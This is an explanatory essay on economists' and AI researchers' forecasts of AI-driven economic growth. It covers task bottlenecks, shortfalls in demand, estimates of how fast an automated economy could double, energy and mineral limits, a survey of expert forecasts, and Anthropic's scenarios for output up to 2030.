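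*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth is delayed because people must still decide which matrix a computer should invert and which hypothesis it should test, and that it takes off only after machines have replaced people in the vast majority of such tasks. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work on the blog Conversable Economist, reaches the same conclusion about total growth but expects earlier benefits for health, because AI may help researchers find treatments.

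### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that, in their view, must all hold for growth to reach 10 percent or more:

1. Machines automate tasks quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents involving AI don't destroy economic value.
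5. Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas, whose claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in that time. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. Moll has bet money that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent in any year up to 2033. The two economists also note that even Anthropic's model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

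Economists have disagreed mainly about how quickly and widely AI will automate tasks. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year, estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026), a Chinese essay on economists' forecasts, explains that he multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The share was only about 5 percent, which implies an average saving of about 13 percent. *Eureka all day long* (2025) reports that the estimate relied partly on research from 2023. *AI's phony war?*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please, puts the result at about 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

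AI has overtaken the 5 percent figure. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a member of an Oxford research group reports its estimate that up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation. But a larger share alone doesn't bring explosive growth. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut the cost of each by the same 13 percent, productivity would rise by 6.6 percent over ten years, or a little over 0.6 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned Acemoglu's choice of data, also arrived at about 0.7 points a year. Much faster growth would require AI to cut costs by far more than 13 percent. The method is reliable only for small changes, so it is of little use for studying an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

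The second assumption is about what people buy. Moll and Imas expect spending to move towards things that machines can't fully produce, such as messy jobs, services that depend on a relationship with a person, and goods that need scarce materials. Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, published on Ghosts of Electricity, uses artificial light as an example. The price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and light is now a tiny part of the economy because people want only so much of it. Making it cheaper still would add almost nothing to total output.

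The Korea Times article applies the same reasoning to whole industries. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only about 20 percent, or 1.8 percent a year over ten years. The article assumes that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality. That is reasonable for software alone but much less so for capable robots, so 20 percent is a fair estimate of the gain if robots turn out to be less capable than hoped.

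Jones gives a reason to take the fourth assumption seriously. If every link in a chain is essential, an attacker needs to break only one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and the damage could spread to everything that depends on the target. So the same complementarity that delays the gains from AI could make the harm come sooner. But to hold growth down for a decade, an attack would have to do lasting damage, or attacks would have to keep coming.

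The fifth assumption is about how much new technology fast growth needs. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the usual 2 percent. The world once went from covered wagons to rockets in 90 years. The comparison assumes that growth must come from new technology, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, explosive growth needs no new technology if machine workers are cheap and require little equipment.

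For this reason Moll and Imas are probably too strict in requiring all five assumptions. The first three are harder to do without. The economy can't grow quickly for long if a large part of spending goes to things that are in short supply, or if nobody buys what machines make.

### Who would buy everything

If machines did most of the work, most people might have no wages to spend. Imas's essay starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who eat fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines can catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts, the workers earn nothing. The island can now produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most machines stand idle and output falls.

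The essay also gives a numerical example. Output is 100, and workers receive 60 percent of it. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, which averages 62 cents across all income. People also spend 38 on necessities whatever their income. Total spending is then 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100, which matches output. If AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent, average spending out of each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. If cheaper goods raise spending on necessities only to 40, output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

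Imas doubts that this will happen, and so do most economists who forecast the effects of AI. When Imas wrote, all the forecasts that the researcher Tom Cunningham had collected were for positive growth. The example depends on people having almost everything they want. If cheaper goods led them to raise their basic spending from 38 to about 77, output wouldn't fall, even with a labour share of 5 percent. Past generations didn't want air conditioning, foreign holidays or video games until someone invented them, and owners may find new things to buy too.

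The example also leaves out investment. Money that owners don't spend on themselves can pay for new machines and buildings, and interest rates normally fall until firms want to borrow what others save. In a version that includes investment, the economy avoids a slump only if it invests more than half its output, up from 15 percent. Imas considers this unrealistic without many more profitable projects. But full automation might create such projects, and explosive growth would probably require investment on about that scale anyway. The boom could still end in a slump if owners eventually decided they had no use for what the machines made.

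Governments could intervene well before output fell. Imas suggests a public investment fund that would give everyone a share of the income from capital, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money. That would keep people spending without discouraging investment. Labour's share of income would also probably fall over many years, giving governments time to respond.

*Robots Are Us*, a paper by Seth Benzell and colleagues, describes a slower way automation could make people poorer. Young people save out of their wages, so if automation cuts wages, they save less, and over time the economy has less capital. Older people who already own capital benefit, while later generations lose. This happens only if owners spend their gains instead of reinvesting them or leaving them to children who reinvest them. Weak demand is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth than technology allows, but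 it gives little reason to expect the economy to shrink.

### When the economy doubles and GDP doesn't

Full automation might not produce fast growth in official figures, even with plenty of buyers. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example with two goods. At first only one exists, and its production grows by 2 percent a year. Then a breakthrough allows machines to make everything and makes the second good possible. People value each extra unit of the old good less than the last, but they value every unit of the new good equally, so they spend all their extra income on the new good. Productive capacity and GDP both grow by 30 percent a year for 14 years, by which time people buy 66 units of the new good for every unit of the old one.

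After that, the economy doubles its output of the old good every year but gets no better at making the new one. The old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, and that share stays the same because its price halves each time the quantity doubles. Its weight in GDP growth equals that share, so GDP grows by 100 ÷ 67, or 1.5 percent a year, which is less than before the breakthrough. Without the new good, GDP would have doubled every year, but people would have been worse off.

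Trammell distinguishes this example from the cost disease because no human task holds the economy back. In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel argued that the two are basically the same. Riedel wrote that growth slows because of what people want, and would slow even if the second good had always been available. Past growth would then still be a reasonable guide, since new wants have drawn spending away from old goods many times before. Riedel expected fast GDP growth as long as some people keep wanting things that an economy can expand without limit, such as space exploration.

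Trammell doesn't think the example is a strong reason to expect slow growth either. In the same post, he writes that sufficiently advanced AI is much more likely than not to eventually push growth above 10 percent, the fastest rate that East Asian economies sustained while catching up with richer ones. The example matters more for interpreting predictions like Douglas's, which was about adding productive capacity equal to a second world GDP. Capacity could grow that much while measured output grew much more slowly, if people spent most of their money on new things that were still hard to make.

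### How long full automation would take

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks disappear once machines can do every task, and Jones and Tonetti agree. With complete automation, their model becomes an AK model with ever better machines, and growth explodes. But they think some tasks will need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient at night. Better robots might learn to do the wiring. Care is harder to judge, because it may be a human-intrinsic good, which people value partly because a person provides it.

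*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines eventually take over everything. If that takes 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year. If it takes five, growth rises to about 19 percent a year, which doubles output every four years. The growth rates are nearly the same, but an economy that reaches that growth 15 years earlier would be far larger by the 2040s.

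Growth can also speed up long before automation is complete. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulations with the GATE model give growth of more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Such early effects surprised Epoch AI's researchers. The model uses a σ of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value, so tasks that still need people hold growth back less.

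A rough calculation suggests that the speed of automation matters even more than σ. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the tasks that people do, can do an unlimited amount of them, and lets workers move to the remaining 70 percent. Output rises to about 2.5 times its original level if σ is 0.6, and to about 1.7 times if σ is 0.3. If the change takes five years, growth averages about 20 percent a year in the first case and 11 percent in the second. If it takes twenty years, growth averages less than 5 percent a year in both. Double-digit growth is possible for a few years even on Jones and Tonetti's view of bottlenecks, provided that automation is much faster than they expect and firms can build the machines in time.

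Critics think they expect too little growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that their model assumes new ideas spread evenly over all tasks, although firms would have good reason to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself and digital workers that firms can multiply, and its numbers come from decades when neither existed. The article acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

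The model of Aghion and colleagues lets us compare these expectations with the past. When machines take over some of the remaining human tasks, workers can do more of the others. If this happens at a steady rate and the stock of machines keeps up, output per worker grows by a factor of (1 − x)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ)) a year, where x is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires x to be 17 percent, and annual doubling requires 38 percent. With σ at 0.6, the figures are about 10 and 24 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7 percent a year for American business since 1950 and 4.2 percent for the computer industry, the fastest they measured. Even with σ at 0.6, growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over work in care homes and on building sites, as well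 as in offices, more than twice as fast as they did in the computer industry. Annual doubling would require nearly six times the computer industry's rate.

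## How fast machines, factories and power supply could double

Most research on explosive growth is about whether output could grow by 30 percent a year, which would double it in 2.6 years. Doubling every year is much harder, because the economy would have only one year to build a second set of everything it uses. If machines can do all the work, growth is limited by the physical doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots, factories, mines and power plants takes to build an equal stock while also replacing what wears out.

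Take a plant that costs $100 million, makes $50 million worth of equipment a year and loses a tenth of its value each year. If the owners turn all the equipment into more plants, they have $140 million of plants after one year and $196 million after two, so the value of their plants doubles in slightly over two years. If half of what the plants make goes to consumers instead, growth falls to 15 percent a year and doubling takes five years. If the owners reinvest everything but each new plant takes an extra year to start work, growth is 29 percent. To double every year with no delay, the original plant would have to make $110 million of equipment a year, enough to repay its cost in eleven months.

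Wear affects growth less than speed does. If plants ran at full strength for ten years and then broke down, growth would be 49 percent, because few plants in such a fast-growing economy would be ten years old.

### What industrial accounts imply

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and adds the equipment and buildings each industry needs. Binder then calculates which mix of industries could copy itself fastest if it reinvested everything. The calculation assumes that robots and computers replace the workers, but that every industry keeps the methods it used in 2017.

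If machine labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do today, this economy would double in 1.1 years. Full reinvestment gave much slower growth, 28 percent, in the earlier round-number example, mainly because much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and hospitals, which don't make machines. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5 to 20 percent of output, machinery from 1 to 17 percent and basic metals from under 1 to 7 percent.

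Machine labour adds little to the cost. A $30,000 robot working nearly non-stop would do about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would repay its price in six weeks. An AI server costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre, and Binder estimates that it could do the thinking of about 130 workers, which comes to about $3,300 per worker. The AK argument needs capital requirements to be this low. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude. If it were a hundred times Binder's figure, each machine worker would need about $330,000 of computing equipment, not much less than the capital per American worker today.

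The table shows how long the economy takes to double as Binder adds costs one at a time. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Doubling time in years | Plants used as today | Plants staffed day and night | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
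| Building takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. With consumption included, it would grow by roughly 40 to 80 percent a year, which is explosive but short of annual doubling. In the last row, people reinvest between half and three fifths of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Binder suspects that rivalry between countries would push them to reinvest more, because a country that saved everything would, after two years, produce twice as much as one that started out equal but saved half. Annual doubling would require people to keep consumption that low for as long as the boom lasted.

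Better methods could help offset the growth lost to consumption. In a later part of the series, Binder removes the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work in a business, and replaces durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Some old methods also become attractive again because workers would now be cheap. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers ties up less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. With these changes and everything reinvested, the economy doubles in four to eight months. If consumption slowed growth in the same proportion as before, doubling would take about 8 to 15 months. Some of these savings are much less certain than others. Claude, an AI model, estimated how far engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment, and Binder says no measurements support those estimates.

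Binder lists other work that puts the doubling time at about a year under full automation, including a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson and *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The researcher Carl Shulman expects a shorter time, and says in 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that doubling every few months might be a conservative estimate, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested growing robots from living tissue, because fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days. Binder replies that the fastest algae double in a couple of hours but can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures. These organisms show that physics allows fast copying, but nobody has an industrial process that grows like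 a fruit fly, so Binder's figure of about a year is the better guide to the 2030s.

All these estimates begin after full automation has arrived. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder by Forethought's Fin Moorhouse (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026), objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder measures physical output, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) does not convert it into GDP because prices would change too much, so GDP might grow more slowly.

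### Starting from today's economy

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't immediately switch to making machines. In the second part of the series, Binder models the fastest route from today's American economy to the machine-building one, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country now makes so little of them. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, since they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

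If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to start work, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. If 30 percent of output is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth further, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Demolishing unneeded buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most.

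If full automation arrived at the start of 2030, then on the middle set of assumptions power supply would be about ten times its present size by 2040, growing about 26 percent a year on average. Growth in the last few years of that decade would count as explosive, but ten annual doublings would have multiplied power supply by a thousand. Binder points out that the economy might get a head start if partial automation had already shifted it towards making machines. Growth might also be delayed while investors hesitated and the first automated building crews gained experience.

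Robots would be scarce at first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025. In their scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots become able to do most manual work. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes for the joints, and the world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

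If each robot worked as many hours as four people, ten million would add the equivalent of about 1 percent of the world's workforce each year. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build more robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. Even so, production would have to double several more times before machine workers outnumbered human ones.

### The fastest growth on record

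No large economy has come close to doubling in a year. American output grew by about 19 percent in 1942, when the country could still put idle workers and factories to use. Epoch AI notes that East Asian economies peaked at about 12 percent a year in the twentieth century, a rate that doubles output in six years. Individual industries have grown much faster. The table uses Denain and Rivière's figures for yearly production.

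| Industry | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years |
| Drones, 2022–2025 | 2.7 years |
| American and European artillery shells, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 16 months |
| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 6 months |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months |
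| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |

Industries can grow like this while they are small because they take workers, steel and buildings from the rest of the economy, which an economy doubling as a whole cannot do. During World War II, car makers converted their factories to build military vehicles, and production dropped sharply as soon as the demand ended. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

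The world's AI computing capacity has more than doubled each year recently, from a small base. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and guessed that it could rise a hundredfold. That leaves room for six or seven doublings, or a few more if chips become more efficient, before AI can expand only as fast as the power supply. Shulman estimates that the computer industry's revenue has historically risen by only about a fifth of a doubling each time computing power doubled.

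### What would slow the building

Many of today's delays would shrink, because scarcity raises prices, high prices attract investment, and machine crews could work all night. Delays caused by chemistry, the law or a fixed total supply would shrink much less.

In an economy that doubles every year, a dollar tied up in an unfinished factory has to earn twice as much once the factory opens if it waits one year, and four times as much if it waits two. The average dollar waits only about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. According to Denain and Rivière, factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though firms can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in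 three to six months. If new buildings instead took two years to become useful, the economy's doubling time, with all output reinvested, would rise from under 11 months to 17.

Some production delays would remain however many robots were available. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure, an advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and smelters and chip plants need time to reach full production. Binder assumes that machines could cut most production cycles to a third of their current length but leaves curing times unchanged. As growth gets faster, these delays take up a larger share of each doubling time, and making equipment more productive does less to shorten it.

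Electricity is the industry that takes longest to copy itself. Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), points out that efficient solar panels in good locations already repay the energy used to make them in under a year, but the panels also need factories, metal and transmission lines. In Binder's calculations, if solar power replaces fossil fuels, a power plant takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, and the whole economy can't double in less than about 1.4 years even if nobody consumes anything. Binder's comparison of energy sources assumes solar plants have only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little for a reliable supply. With today's methods, annual doubling therefore requires either burning fossil fuels or much better solar equipment.

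Binder's proposed equipment would last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, a system of very thin solar panels, a grid and batteries could generate as much energy as it took to make. The system and the factories that make it could double in two weeks to a month. Binder developed the design with Claude's help, and it relies on a type of solar cell that no one makes at scale yet. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and chips might limit economic growth once energy no longer does.

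Buyers of large transformers, which connect power plants and data centres to the grid, wait years for equipment that takes about three months to make. Binder counts only the three months, reasoning that a queue means there are too few factories. That is reasonable once the machine economy is growing steadily, but during the first doubling buyers would still have to wait in the queue.

Chip production might be harder to scale up than Binder's averages suggest. One reader argued that doubling output of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow chip factories by building more of them early. Data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix. But Binder hadn't studied chip-making separately, and the tables could hide a bottleneck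 inside a larger industry. Extra spending helps only if the few firms that make the most advanced equipment can expand too.

Most minerals would last for several doublings. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining about another 800 million tonnes, out of reserves of 980 million. At ten times today's capital, miners would be approaching ore so poor that the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. The heat-resistant magnets in many motors use dysprosium, and miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare-earth material for each tonne of it.

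Oil would run short first. By Binder's estimate, doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain recoverable, and there would not be enough for a fivefold increase with today's methods at any price. Natural gas might last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would have catastrophic effects on the climate.

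Governments could slow growth more than geology does. Binder's building times leave out the wait for permits, which can add years to a mine or a power line. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of Moorhouse's interview, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even with heavy regulation. That may be true if regulation only adds costs, which American industrial data already include, but it is much less likely if projects also have to wait years for permits. Shulman replies that China and Dubai put up whole cities quickly, and that more places would allow building if it were far more profitable. Binder adds that any country that refused to allow it would fall behind those that did.

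A rough calculation suggests that bans in only some countries would mostly delay explosive growth. If a region producing a tenth of world output allowed the build-out and grew by 60 percent a year, while everyone else grew by 2 percent, world output would still double in about five years, and its growth would pass 30 percent a year soon afterwards. This holds only if the region has enough land, ore and power, and if other countries don't agree to stop it.

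New designs also need testing. Binder's basic estimate mostly avoids this by using existing industrial methods, but it assumes that engineers have finished developing capable robots and AI workers. The faster estimates also require new equipment. Testing a solar panel outdoors for a designed lifespan of one year takes a year, and by then an economy that doubles annually is twice as large. Half its capital would be less than a year old, so a fault that appeared only after many months could affect much of it. Machines could run thousands of tests at once and use heat to age materials faster, but some faults appear only in ordinary use.

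### How many doublings could follow one another

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, enough for eight doublings if energy use rises in step with output. Reflective Disequilibrium includes panels at sea and assumes the efficiency of the best laboratory cells, which gives a thousand times present use, or ten doublings. Forethought's estimate of about 3,000 times present use gives between eleven and twelve. An economy that doubled every year would therefore reach the limit of the Earth's solar power in about a decade.

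People would object long before then, since they also need land for farms, homes and forests. If panels could cover only a twentieth of the land, there would be room for four doublings. Materials might also run short. Binder's thin panels would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, though engineers could probably design panels without caesium and extract iodine from seawater. Covering all land would take more than three times the world's identified copper resources.

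Fusion or fission would need much less land than solar panels but would heat the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, whereas fusion, fission and fossil fuels add new heat (DSHR's Blog, 2026). *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies the same reasoning to computing, which turns the electricity it uses into heat.

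The warming is easy to estimate because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. After seven doublings, non-solar energy use would be about 2,300 terawatts, or 2 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and would warm the planet by a little over 1°C. After ten doublings it would be 15 percent, and the warming would be about 10°C, before counting any effects on clouds or ice. Neither machine labour nor high prices can change this. Shulman considers it the hardest limit to engineer around and expects industry to move into space, where about two billion times as much solar energy is available. That would allow about 30 more doublings, but only if mines, factories and power plants could copy themselves away from Earth.

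For the economy to double every year for fifteen years without using more energy than the Earth receives from the sun, each unit of output would have to use between a tenth and a hundredth of the energy it uses now. Part of that saving could come from more efficient machines. The rest would have to come from people spending their money on things that need little energy, such as better medicines or software, rather than on more steel, travel and heating.

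## What forecasters expect and what the data show so far

Binder's doubling times start from the day machines can do every job, but they don't cover when that day will come or how quickly firms would then use the machines. Economists and AI researchers have tried to answer both questions with surveys, models and bets, and the last two years of data provide a first check on their answers.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

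Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked four groups to forecast the US economy up to 2050: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts were paid $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 invited finished it, and some of them didn't meet the researchers' criteria. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for these differences lowered their growth forecasts slightly.

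Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI's abilities at the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
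- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use these abilities, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario happens.

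| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |

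The economists expect AI to raise growth above the roughly 2 percent in most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the American economy in 2050 to be about 25 percent larger than they otherwise forecast. In that case, they also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023. Even at 3.5 percent growth, the economy would take 20 years to double.

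The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Several economists noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. The most optimistic respondents mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and some doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful figure in such a world.

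These reasons are stronger for 2030 than for 2050. In the rapid scenario, machines become capable of nearly full automation, and by 2050 firms would have had twenty years to put them to use. A forecast of 3.5 percent implies that firms would still be using them sparingly, or that the few remaining human tasks would hold back everything else, as Jones and Tonetti's bottlenecks could. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, thought that even the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, so it would be at least half complete by 2050.

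The economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s, given rapid progress, was 1 to 7 percent. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' ranges into one distribution, it implied a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives a roughly 1.4 percent chance that progress is rapid and growth exceeds 8.4 percent.

### Why AI developers expect so much more

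In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collects published estimates from 14 studies of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to Epoch AI's 30, and twelve are below 3 points. The International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast 0.2 points or less, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5. The two higher estimates come from GATE and the model by Korinek and Suh, which simulate economies where machines take over most or all tasks. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

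*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) describes a chart by Cunningham that sorts forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Moll and Imas cite his collection as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among insiders. At Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent annual growth, output would double in five to seven years. Doubling would take 34 years if the economy grew 2 percent a year plus the 0.07 points in Acemoglu's estimate for AI.

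Cunningham thinks the two sides mostly agree about economics and disagree about what AI will be able to do. If so, economists who came to expect very capable AI would also expect very fast growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much forecasts still differed when everyone assumed the same AI progress. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth remained, so they conclude that people differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy.

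Both views may be partly right. The survey's scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely firms use it, so the researchers count disagreement about the speed of adoption as disagreement about economic effects. Developers may also expect AI to be more capable than it is in the rapid scenario.

The survey also shows that AI leaders' public predictions are a poor guide to what others in the field think. The median AI expert expects 3 percent growth in the late 2040s, or 5.3 percent if AI progresses rapidly, which is about half of Amodei's lower figure. But the group is small, and nearly half of its members work on policy rather than at AI companies.

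### An economic model from an AI developer

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), shows how AI's abilities could turn into economic output by 2030. The institute is part of the AI developer Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people expecting large effects from AI. But the paper states its assumptions openly, and its mildest scenario gives a gain only slightly larger than Acemoglu's.

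The model divides the economy's work into tasks. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can do, how much of that work firms use it for, and how much cheaper it makes each task. In the middle scenario, called substantial change, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do, measured by wages, and firms use it for 40 percent of that, or 12 percent of all work. AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 36 percent, and since wages are 60 percent of income, costs across the whole economy fall by about 3 percent.

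Output rises more, by 8.3 percent. AI replaces the worker instead of helping in three quarters of the cases where firms use it. Firms then need more machines, investors supply them because capital earns a higher return, and the displaced workers eventually produce something else.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
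| Part of that work for which firms use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| All work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Cut in the cost of each task | 26 percent | 36 percent | 55 percent |
| Cases in which AI replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |

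In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth climbs steeply to 15 percent a year, averaging about 10 percent from mid-2026 to 2030. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

The effect would vary greatly among workers. Management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the model classifies as cognitive, employ 62 percent of American workers. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, which alone would be about 12 percent of the whole workforce. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as building and electrical work, are 34 percent higher because the economy is richer and AI can't yet do that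 work.

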